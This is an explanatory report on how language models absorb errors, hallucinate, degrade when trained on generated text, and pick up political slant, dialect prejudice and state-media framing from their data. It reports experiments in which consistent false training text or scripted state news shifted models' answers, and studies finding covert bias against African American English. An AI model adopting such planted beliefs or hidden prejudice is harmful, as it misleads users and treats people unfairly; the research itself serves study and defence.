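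Errors that follow a learnable pattern can do damage out of proportion to their number. In one test, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The correct solution's share fell to 43–45%, although that solution remained more probable than the wrong answer the pattern picked out. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only assigned less probability to the right answer.

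The proportion of false solutions also matters. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The result for consistent errors also held on Wikipedia paragraphs after Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Models favoured the truth over this rule, in 55.6% of comparisons at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for it.

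The paper's title comes from the idea that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress than a jumble of errors. The current version no longer treats this idea as established. Krestnikov has also withdrawn three earlier claims: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that models favour consistent errors over the truth, and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

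Much of the problem came from comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. If a model assigns a probability of 50% to the truth and 5% to each of ten wrong answers, the truth is more probable in every comparison, even though the model is equally likely to be wrong. By that method, the 86-million-parameter model had appeared to favour the truth in 87.4% of pairs.

However, a reader who sees only the top answer benefits when errors are split among different wrong answers. When the models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most probable token, the largest one trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for the one trained on consistent errors. Even if training does little to favour the correct answer, it can still rank first because the wrong answers divide the remaining probability among themselves.

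These models are tiny by commercial standards, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a wrong rule is easy to define. Krestnikov makes no claims about the models people use. Real falsehoods also fall between the two extremes, though a government that controls its press can deliberately make many outlets consistent.

A model could avoid learning the errors of a wrong majority if its training identified which sources to discount. *REALM* (2026) describes fine-tuning on labels from three annotators, two of whom answered almost at random. With ordinary training, the model learned their errors, while a method that estimated each annotator's reliability gave them less weight and did better. That method requires a record of which annotator supplied each label, and ordinary pretraining usually discards the equivalent information about web pages.

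The documents themselves may offer a partial substitute. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), events that annotators had marked as certainly false appeared together in the same news article about twice as often as chance would predict. One false statement on a page is therefore some evidence of others, and a model could use it. This helps less when a false claim appears on an otherwise accurate page, as an unexplained 1740 often does.

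### Errors that appear in no document

Clean data would not make a model error-free. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend their earlier work on why models invent facts. Their argument starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. A model's probabilities can serve as such a judge: if a statement's probability is above a certain threshold, count it as valid. The rate of false statements that the model generates is then at least

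2 × (rate of wrong judgements) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that sound plausible, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies around that threshold. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small too. If the model can't tell a true birthday from a false one, it will generate false ones.

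A model can learn grammar from patterns across many sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it needs to have seen the date, preferably more than once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first linked the error rate for such arbitrary facts to the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A large share of facts seen only once suggests that many others were never seen, just as a naturalist who keeps catching new species can conclude that many more are still uncaught. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because they appear so often.

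Repetition in the training data does not prevent every error. Models have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in many catalogues and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

These limits apply to pretrained models that have not learned to decline to answer. A model can avoid giving a false birthday by saying that it doesn't know, so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that fabrication is inevitable. However, the usual tests discourage such answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

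In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and give no answer if the two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
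| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a large share of every model's errors but also lowered its accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question helped only partly. When the scoring made one wrong answer cancel out three right ones, all four models without the check would have scored higher by never answering.

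Asking a model the same question twice can expose invented facts because they tend to vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. A falsehood that the model learned from thousands of pages is likely to be the same each time. Post-training can correct some of these falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers are more likely to target a famous myth than an error in an obscure date.

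A majority vote over many answers can fail when the model never produces the right one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three models each answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, while running a program to calculate the answer corrected more errors than it introduced.

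Asking other models does not reliably correct errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which model is right.

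### When generated text becomes training data

Models' mistakes can also end up on the web and enter the next model's training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on generated text causes lasting defects, and that rare material disappears first. They called this model collapse and found it in both language models and simpler statistical models.

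Sampling alone can make a rare claim disappear. Suppose one in a thousand pages about Penn's founding gives 1751, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. If it then writes a thousand pages to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them gives 1751. If none does, a successor trained only on those pages could not recover the date.

Low temperature speeds up the loss. Suppose each model in a chain is trained only on text that the previous one generated at T = 0.5, and learns the proportions in that text perfectly. If one answer starts at 60% and the only alternative at 40%, the majority answer rises to 69% in the first round of generated text, 84% in the second and 96% in the third. The minority answer falls to 4%, whether or not it was true.

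Model collapse depends largely on generated text replacing the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), proposed that developers keep the real data and add generated text to it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), several studies have found that keeping the real data in this way mitigates collapse, while training on generated text alone makes it inevitable.

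Later theory supports the distinction, with qualifications. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that full replacement causes collapse in a simplified setting with bell-curve data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Even a model that avoids collapse and keeps its range can still learn errors from the generated pages.

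A Pew study from August 2026 found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages put online after ChatGPT came out, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a page on a site critical of AI. Such signs do not show how much of a page a model wrote, or whether anyone checked it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal studies usually follow a single chain of models, whereas on the web thousands of models add to and learn from the same pool of text. An invented fact could therefore pass from one company's model to another's, and their later agreement would look like confirmation.

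It is less clear how much damage this has done so far. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative industries, describes the published evidence on recent models as mixed. Users might not notice a decline. *SynthSentry* (2026), which reviews the experiments, reports that language models in this loop can remain fluent even as they become less factually accurate.

Collapse may not require new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's answers also collapse when the documents it retrieves are ones it wrote itself. That is a harsher test than ordinary web search, where AI-written pages are mixed with human-written ones.

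Developers can protect older material by keeping web archives from before chatbots became common. For later events, they have to find reliable pages among generated ones, often with no record of who or what wrote them.

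## How do human prejudices and political leanings pass into generated text?

Pages written before chatbots existed may be free of AI-generated errors, but they still contain human prejudices, and some groups wrote far more of these pages than others. A model can learn both the prejudices and the imbalance. Developers then change what it has learned, sometimes unintentionally, through the filters they apply and the answers they reward in post-training. The user's wording also affects the generated text.

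### Whose writing reaches the model

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Most of the sites the team could locate were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Among sites run by individuals, 1.1 million belonged to people in the arts, entertainment, sport and media, and 308,000 to people in teaching and library work. These figures exclude people without a website. Where a government controls the press, it also influences what gets published.

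The researchers then ran ten filters like those developers use to select pages. One set of rules removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% of those from legal sites. The same rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, a smaller gap. Some of the lost pages were little more than product lists. But filters that score a page by its resemblance to a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia, also favoured some subjects over others. Language filters could discard English text from countries where pages often mix languages.

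Filters for training data can also remove some dialects more than others. African American English has its own consistent grammar, and more than 30 million people speak it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora with an automatic classifier and found the dialect in as few as 0.007% of documents. That figure is rough, because native speakers who checked a sample from one corpus found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had flagged. Of the 16 filters the team tested, 13 were more likely to remove the dialect than mainstream English.

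The dialect text that remains can also be misleading. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in that corpus with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect.

### Left and right in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political slant in the data behind three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their pretraining data do not overlap. They randomly sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding code and mathematics. They also examined two of Olmo 3's post-training datasets.

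Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as slanted, that label was used, and if they chose opposite directions, Gemma's was used. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, policy positions, and what a document emphasised or left out. The instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, so "left" and "right" here refer to American party politics.

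| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Worked examples | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
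| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral. The rest leaned left more often than right, and the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows because the classifier missed more left-leaning text. On news articles labelled by human experts, it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

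As a check, the team looked at which news outlets the slanted documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents they could match came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because the team's list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, and the team counted only documents the classifier had already marked as slanted.

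Ceron and colleagues next compared data and models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. With S documents in support and O opposed, a dataset's position on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O)

so 70 documents in support and 30 opposed give 0.4. To find the models' positions, the team used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in six versions with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers each time, for 2,160 answers per statement. A score of 1 means that the model always supported a policy and −1 that it always opposed it.

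The models mostly supported welfare, environmental protection and minority rights, and opposed free-market policies and limits on migration, although Pythia slightly favoured such limits. Their positions followed the data closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was highest, at 0.96, for Olmo 3 after its first stage of post-training. It was lowest, at 0.66, for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers and whose result could be due to chance. On law and order, most of the datasets and most of the models had only a weak lean.

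### Changing one stage at a time

A correlation of 0.88 does not show which stage of training gave a model its positions, mainly because all the datasets lean the same way. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Olmo 3's positions would probably match Falcon's data almost as well as its own. Olmo 3's pretraining data, post-training data and answers all favour welfare spending, so either dataset could have produced the answers. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, one per issue.

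Olmo 3 matched its pretraining data at 0.91 to 0.92 before any post-training, which suggests that pretraining is enough to produce the pattern. However, its answers were weaker and less consistent than after post-training. Ceron and colleagues call their findings associative rather than causal.

Showing that training data cause a model's political leaning requires changing the data and keeping everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with two models that were already old, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They pretrained the models further on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. Before and after, they tested the models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic scale and a social one, each running from −10 to 10. Left-wing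 Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal), but most of the other shifts were small.

The team then trained the altered versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy changed little, but the versions made different mistakes. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-wing version scored slightly higher, 86.9 to 86.2. Versions trained on partisan text were also stricter with misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning. The differences are modest and the models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment shows that changing the training text can change how a model later classifies content.

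Changing the post-training data can also have a large effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two popular sets of worked examples, then asked them about contested topics. For the smallest Llama model, training on real chatbot conversations raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on machine-written tasks raised it by only one point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

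Further training on preferred and rejected answers usually changed the models' positions only slightly, because the two answers in each pair tended to express similar values. It had more effect when the researchers built pairs with contrasting values.

Pretraining can also influence post-training. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score answers, which developers usually build from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. In a test that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama by the same developer, using the same ratings, scored "Freedom" highest. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference. Some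 of what looks like the raters' influence may therefore come from pretraining.

Reward models can also penalise a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. A language model trained to raise those scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

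Developers also write guidelines for the people or programs that rate answers. A guideline might require balance on contested issues, but somebody still has to decide which issues are contested. None of these experiments separates the effect of the guidelines from the effect of the raters who apply them.

### What the user's wording brings out

Two people can get opposite answers from the same model about the same policy if they word the question differently. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Answers moved towards the side that uses the term, and also towards the user's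 politics when the user claimed to be liberal or conservative.

The paired terms are not exact synonyms, so a model's answers may sometimes differ because the terms differ in meaning. Even so, a reader who quotes a model's answer to a political question without the question's exact wording leaves out something that affected the answer.

The language of the question also affects the political leaning of the answer. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models gave their most left-wing and libertarian answers in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were closer to the centre or the right, depending on the model.

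### Open and hidden prejudice

The way people write can also suggest their background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked the models about each writer without mentioning race. In one version, the standard texts were translations of the African American English ones, so "I be so happy when I wake up" was paired with "I am so happy when I wake up". In the other, the texts were unrelated tweets. Both versions gave similar results, which the published figures combine.

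One study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard English. In invented trials where the only evidence was the defendant's text, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

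The same models were much more positive when the researchers asked about African Americans directly. Human ratings in post-training seem to have improved only these direct answers. The researchers scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). GPT-3, trained without human ratings, averaged 0.22, and GPT-3.5, trained with them, averaged 1.05. For adjectives associated with the dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Testing a model only with direct questions about a group would miss this hidden prejudice.

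Those models are now several generations old. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models released in 2024 and 2025. The models labeled tweets in African American English and their standard English translations as positive, negative or neutral. They gave the two versions different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of these differences could come from the translations, which another language model produced.

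In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 refused fewer requests when the instructions were in dialect and more when the user claimed to be Black. Dialect prompts also drew more negative content, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results.

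Neither of these newer studies repeated the job and trial experiments or tested the leading commercial models. They show that dialect still affects some models' answers, but not whether today's best-known chatbots share GPT-4's hidden prejudice.

### What a fact-checker would miss

An answer can be slanted without containing a false sentence. Suppose a model answers a question about the University of Pennsylvania's early years by describing the charity school, Franklin's proposal and the charter of 1755, but does not mention slavery, the subject of the project Gladney wrote her page for. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal the omission. It could come from the corpus, if few pages about Penn's founding mention slavery, or from post-training, if raters preferred short answers.

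A default viewpoint is an assumption about whose circumstances count as normal. If a model generates the sentence "The school year starts in September" without naming a country, a reader in England or France will see nothing wrong, but Australian schools start around the end of January. A model could easily learn such defaults because so many of the web's English pages come from the United States and Britain.

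All six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tended to prefer continuations in standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. A model that continues a user's draft this way can replace the writer's voice even if every sentence it produces is grammatical.

A checker needs a list of what a good answer should cover, drawn from a source other than the model, to spot omissions. Asking the same question about a different country or group and comparing the answers helps reveal default assumptions.

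### From 70/30 to 90/10

Training can also make a majority view more dominant than it was in the data. Suppose that 70% of the documents that take a side on a policy support it and 30% oppose it, and that a pretrained model answers in the same proportions. In post-training, the model writes two independent drafts for each question and a rater chooses one. Both drafts oppose the policy 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the rater picks a supportive draft whenever there is one, 91% of the chosen answers support the policy, and a model that learns to imitate them will support it about as often.

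A milder preference has a smaller effect. If the rater chooses the supportive draft in only 60% of the pairs where the drafts disagree, the split becomes 74/26, then 78/22 after a second round. A low temperature can also increase the majority view's share without any rater. None of this makes an individual answer false, but a reader who asks only once cannot tell, even when the opposing view has become a third as common as it was in the data.

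The evidence that this happens to political views is indirect. Ceron and colleagues found that 64% of the slanted documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus lean left, compared with 86% of those in its worked examples for post-training. On five of the eight issues, positions were also stronger in the worked examples than in the pretraining corpora.

However, these figures compare one dataset with another, so they do not show that the model's answers are more lopsided than its data. The correlation cannot show this either, because it would be the same if the model's positions were twice as strong as those in the data.

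Hofmann and colleagues report that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the people in those experiments chose adjectives for a named group, while the models responded to a dialect. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models amplified human prejudice.

### Disputes over measurement and neutrality

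Post-training can reduce bias as well as add to it. It appears to have made GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans more favourable. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on conversations from an older OpenAI model, answers on immigration became more neutral. They suggest this was because the older model often gave neutral answers or refused to take a side. A neutral score can therefore reflect either a balanced answer or an evasive one.

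Critics also question how researchers measure political slant. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass forced models to choose one of the listed answers. Models gave substantively different answers when not forced to choose, and their answers changed again in a more realistic open-ended setting. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) likewise found notable differences between models' ratings and their open-ended answers. People rarely ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a statement, so a questionnaire score may be a poor guide to the slant of what they read.

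*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass test in 14 languages, varying the instructions, answer format and order of options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

A score at the centre can be especially misleading, because a model that picks answers at random will also score there on average. The questionnaire has changed little since 2001, and its centre may not match average opinion in any country.

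*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass test because models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires, though it accepts that fixed options lose detail. According to *GYROval* (2026), studies consistently find that forced choice changes models' answers, but their findings differ on the direction of the change.

The objection also affects some findings more than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a user's wording affected both multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers per statement, which averages out differences in wording, but the answers still come from asking a model to agree or disagree.

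*IssueBench* (2025) offers a more realistic test. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on writing requests from real conversations to make about 2.49 million prompts. Researchers can then count how often a model's writing takes each side.

Better measurement would not settle how a model should answer. The same study points out that people want models to take a consistent position on some issues. Ceron and colleagues consider full neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion an equal chance would mean including defences of Nazism. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* suggests that part of the leftward lean may come from academic and expert consensus in the training data. If so, moving a model to the political centre could make it less accurate on some questions.

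In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and the resulting models tended to lean left. This could be because true statements on these subjects fit left-wing positions more often, or because the people who compiled the datasets chose their examples unevenly, but the experiment does not show which.

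## Can a government that controls its press influence what models say?

Left-leaning and right-leaning writers contradict each other on the web, so a model trained on both has been exposed to more than one side. But a government that controls its press can have hundreds of newspapers print the same account and keep rival accounts from appearing. Research from 2026 indicates that such control already affects what commercial models say, especially when people ask about a country's rulers in that country's own language.

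Governments can also control models directly. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Unlike direct control, influence through training data can reach models whose developers the government does not regulate.

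### Scripted news in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran six studies of this influence, five of them about China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, many of them in commercial papers, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

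They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure they used works out as

similarity = k / √(m × n)

where m and n are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and k is the number they share. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For two articles of equal length, that means sharing a fifth of their sequences. A web page with 2,000 sequences that includes the whole of a 500-sequence article scores 0.5.

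About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated text. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, although the first figure includes copies found on any site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state-coordinated text still matched 12 times as many documents.

The share of matching documents was much higher among those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus.

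OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team tested the companies' models for memorised phrases. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models closely reproduced the remaining words for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were also less predictable by a standard measure, so the models were probably not guessing stock expressions. This is good evidence that the models had seen the wording in training, but it does not show that the wording changed their answers to other questions.

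### Training a model on the scripts

To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds: scripted news, unscripted news from the controlled press on similar topics and dates, or other Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra pretraining.

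After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other documents also moved it in that direction, but less. The unscripted articles were also in Chinese and covered similar events, so language and subject can't easily explain the difference.

When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

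This is the clearest causal evidence in the paper, but it concerns one small model. The percentage also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last, and here the 6,400 scripted articles came at the end of pretraining. They might have far less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment only as a plausible account of what happens in commercial training.

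### The same question in two languages

The scripts had their strongest effect on answers in Chinese. They had some effect in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less in languages with little overlap. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. When language models judged the answers, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For questions that were not about China, the research assistants' figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Questions that real users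 had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

Only the language of the question changed, so these comparisons show that language affects the answer, but not why. People writing in Chinese might be more positive about China out of national pride, even with a free press, but that would not so easily explain why several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. English-language writing is not a neutral standard, and a more favourable answer can sometimes be the more accurate one.

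The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its official language. The researchers asked four models a total of 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in the official language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the models were to answer more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers were similar in both languages or less favourable in the local one.

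This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their people publish online. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared each language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It also appeared only for questions about the country itself, so the models were not generally more positive in those languages.

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that press control best explains all six results together. That seems reasonable, since national pride could explain the gap between languages but not why scripted articles had more effect than unscripted ones. The size of the effect in a commercial model is still unknown. Measuring it would require retraining the model without the state-coordinated text, which only the developer could do.

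The influence may also be unintended. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to affect models in the past, though the researchers expect attempts in future.

### Do newer models still do it?

The models in the paper were old by the time *Nature* published it in May 2026, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between a country's press freedom and how often its own language produced the more favourable answer. The pattern is very consistent, but the correlation does not measure how slanted the answers are.

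All the newer models were also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and they completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older models did. Part of that increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, only the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without commenting on it.

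The team's original study scored refusals like any other answer, but its new one dropped any question the model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, this removed about a third of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that appears in both. *Model Audit* notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China differed little between Chinese and English because the English ones were already strongly favourable. A developer could also close the gap between languages by translating every question before the model answers it, which would leave any slant in the training data untouched.

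### Which broadcasters the crawlers still reach

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. They used a database that distinguishes outlets under a government's editorial control, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

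Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, partly because publishers withheld consent by blocking crawlers, while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

The 93% is a share of state media pages only. State media, controlled and independent together, made up just 0.36% of English pages in the crawl in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in between. Multiplying the published shares suggests that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The main change since 2013 is therefore that independent public broadcasters have nearly disappeared from the crawl. These figures exclude private newspapers and anything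 a developer obtains by other means.

The result also depends on which year's labels are used. Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, and by 2025 the database had changed its label for the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

In some smaller languages, state media make up a much larger part of the web text available for training.

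| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets as a share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About a tenth of the Uyghur pages therefore come from government-controlled outlets, though the same government may not control them all. State media supply almost as large a share of the Māori and Scottish Gaelic pages as of the Khmer pages, but the Māori and Scottish Gaelic outlets are independent broadcasters.

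For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and collections of state text, so the figures are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues also counted pages by web address, which misses any article copied to another site, and most of the matches in the earlier study were on other sites.

### Whose Crimea?

State media can also influence an answer when a model retrieves articles while answering a question. Russian and Ukrainian outlets describe the same events in incompatible terms. One Russian article in Li and colleagues' dataset describes Crimea as "rejoining" Russia, while a Ukrainian article describes Russia as annexing it. For this comparison, they had about 216,000 English-language articles from Russian state outlets and only about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones.

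Researchers asked four models, all now old, 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question was in the language of a country that claims the territory, and the models had to choose which country it belongs to. When the models retrieved articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question was in, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which those outlets publish for foreign readers. Retrieving articles from all the claimants' state media made every model's answers more consistent across languages.

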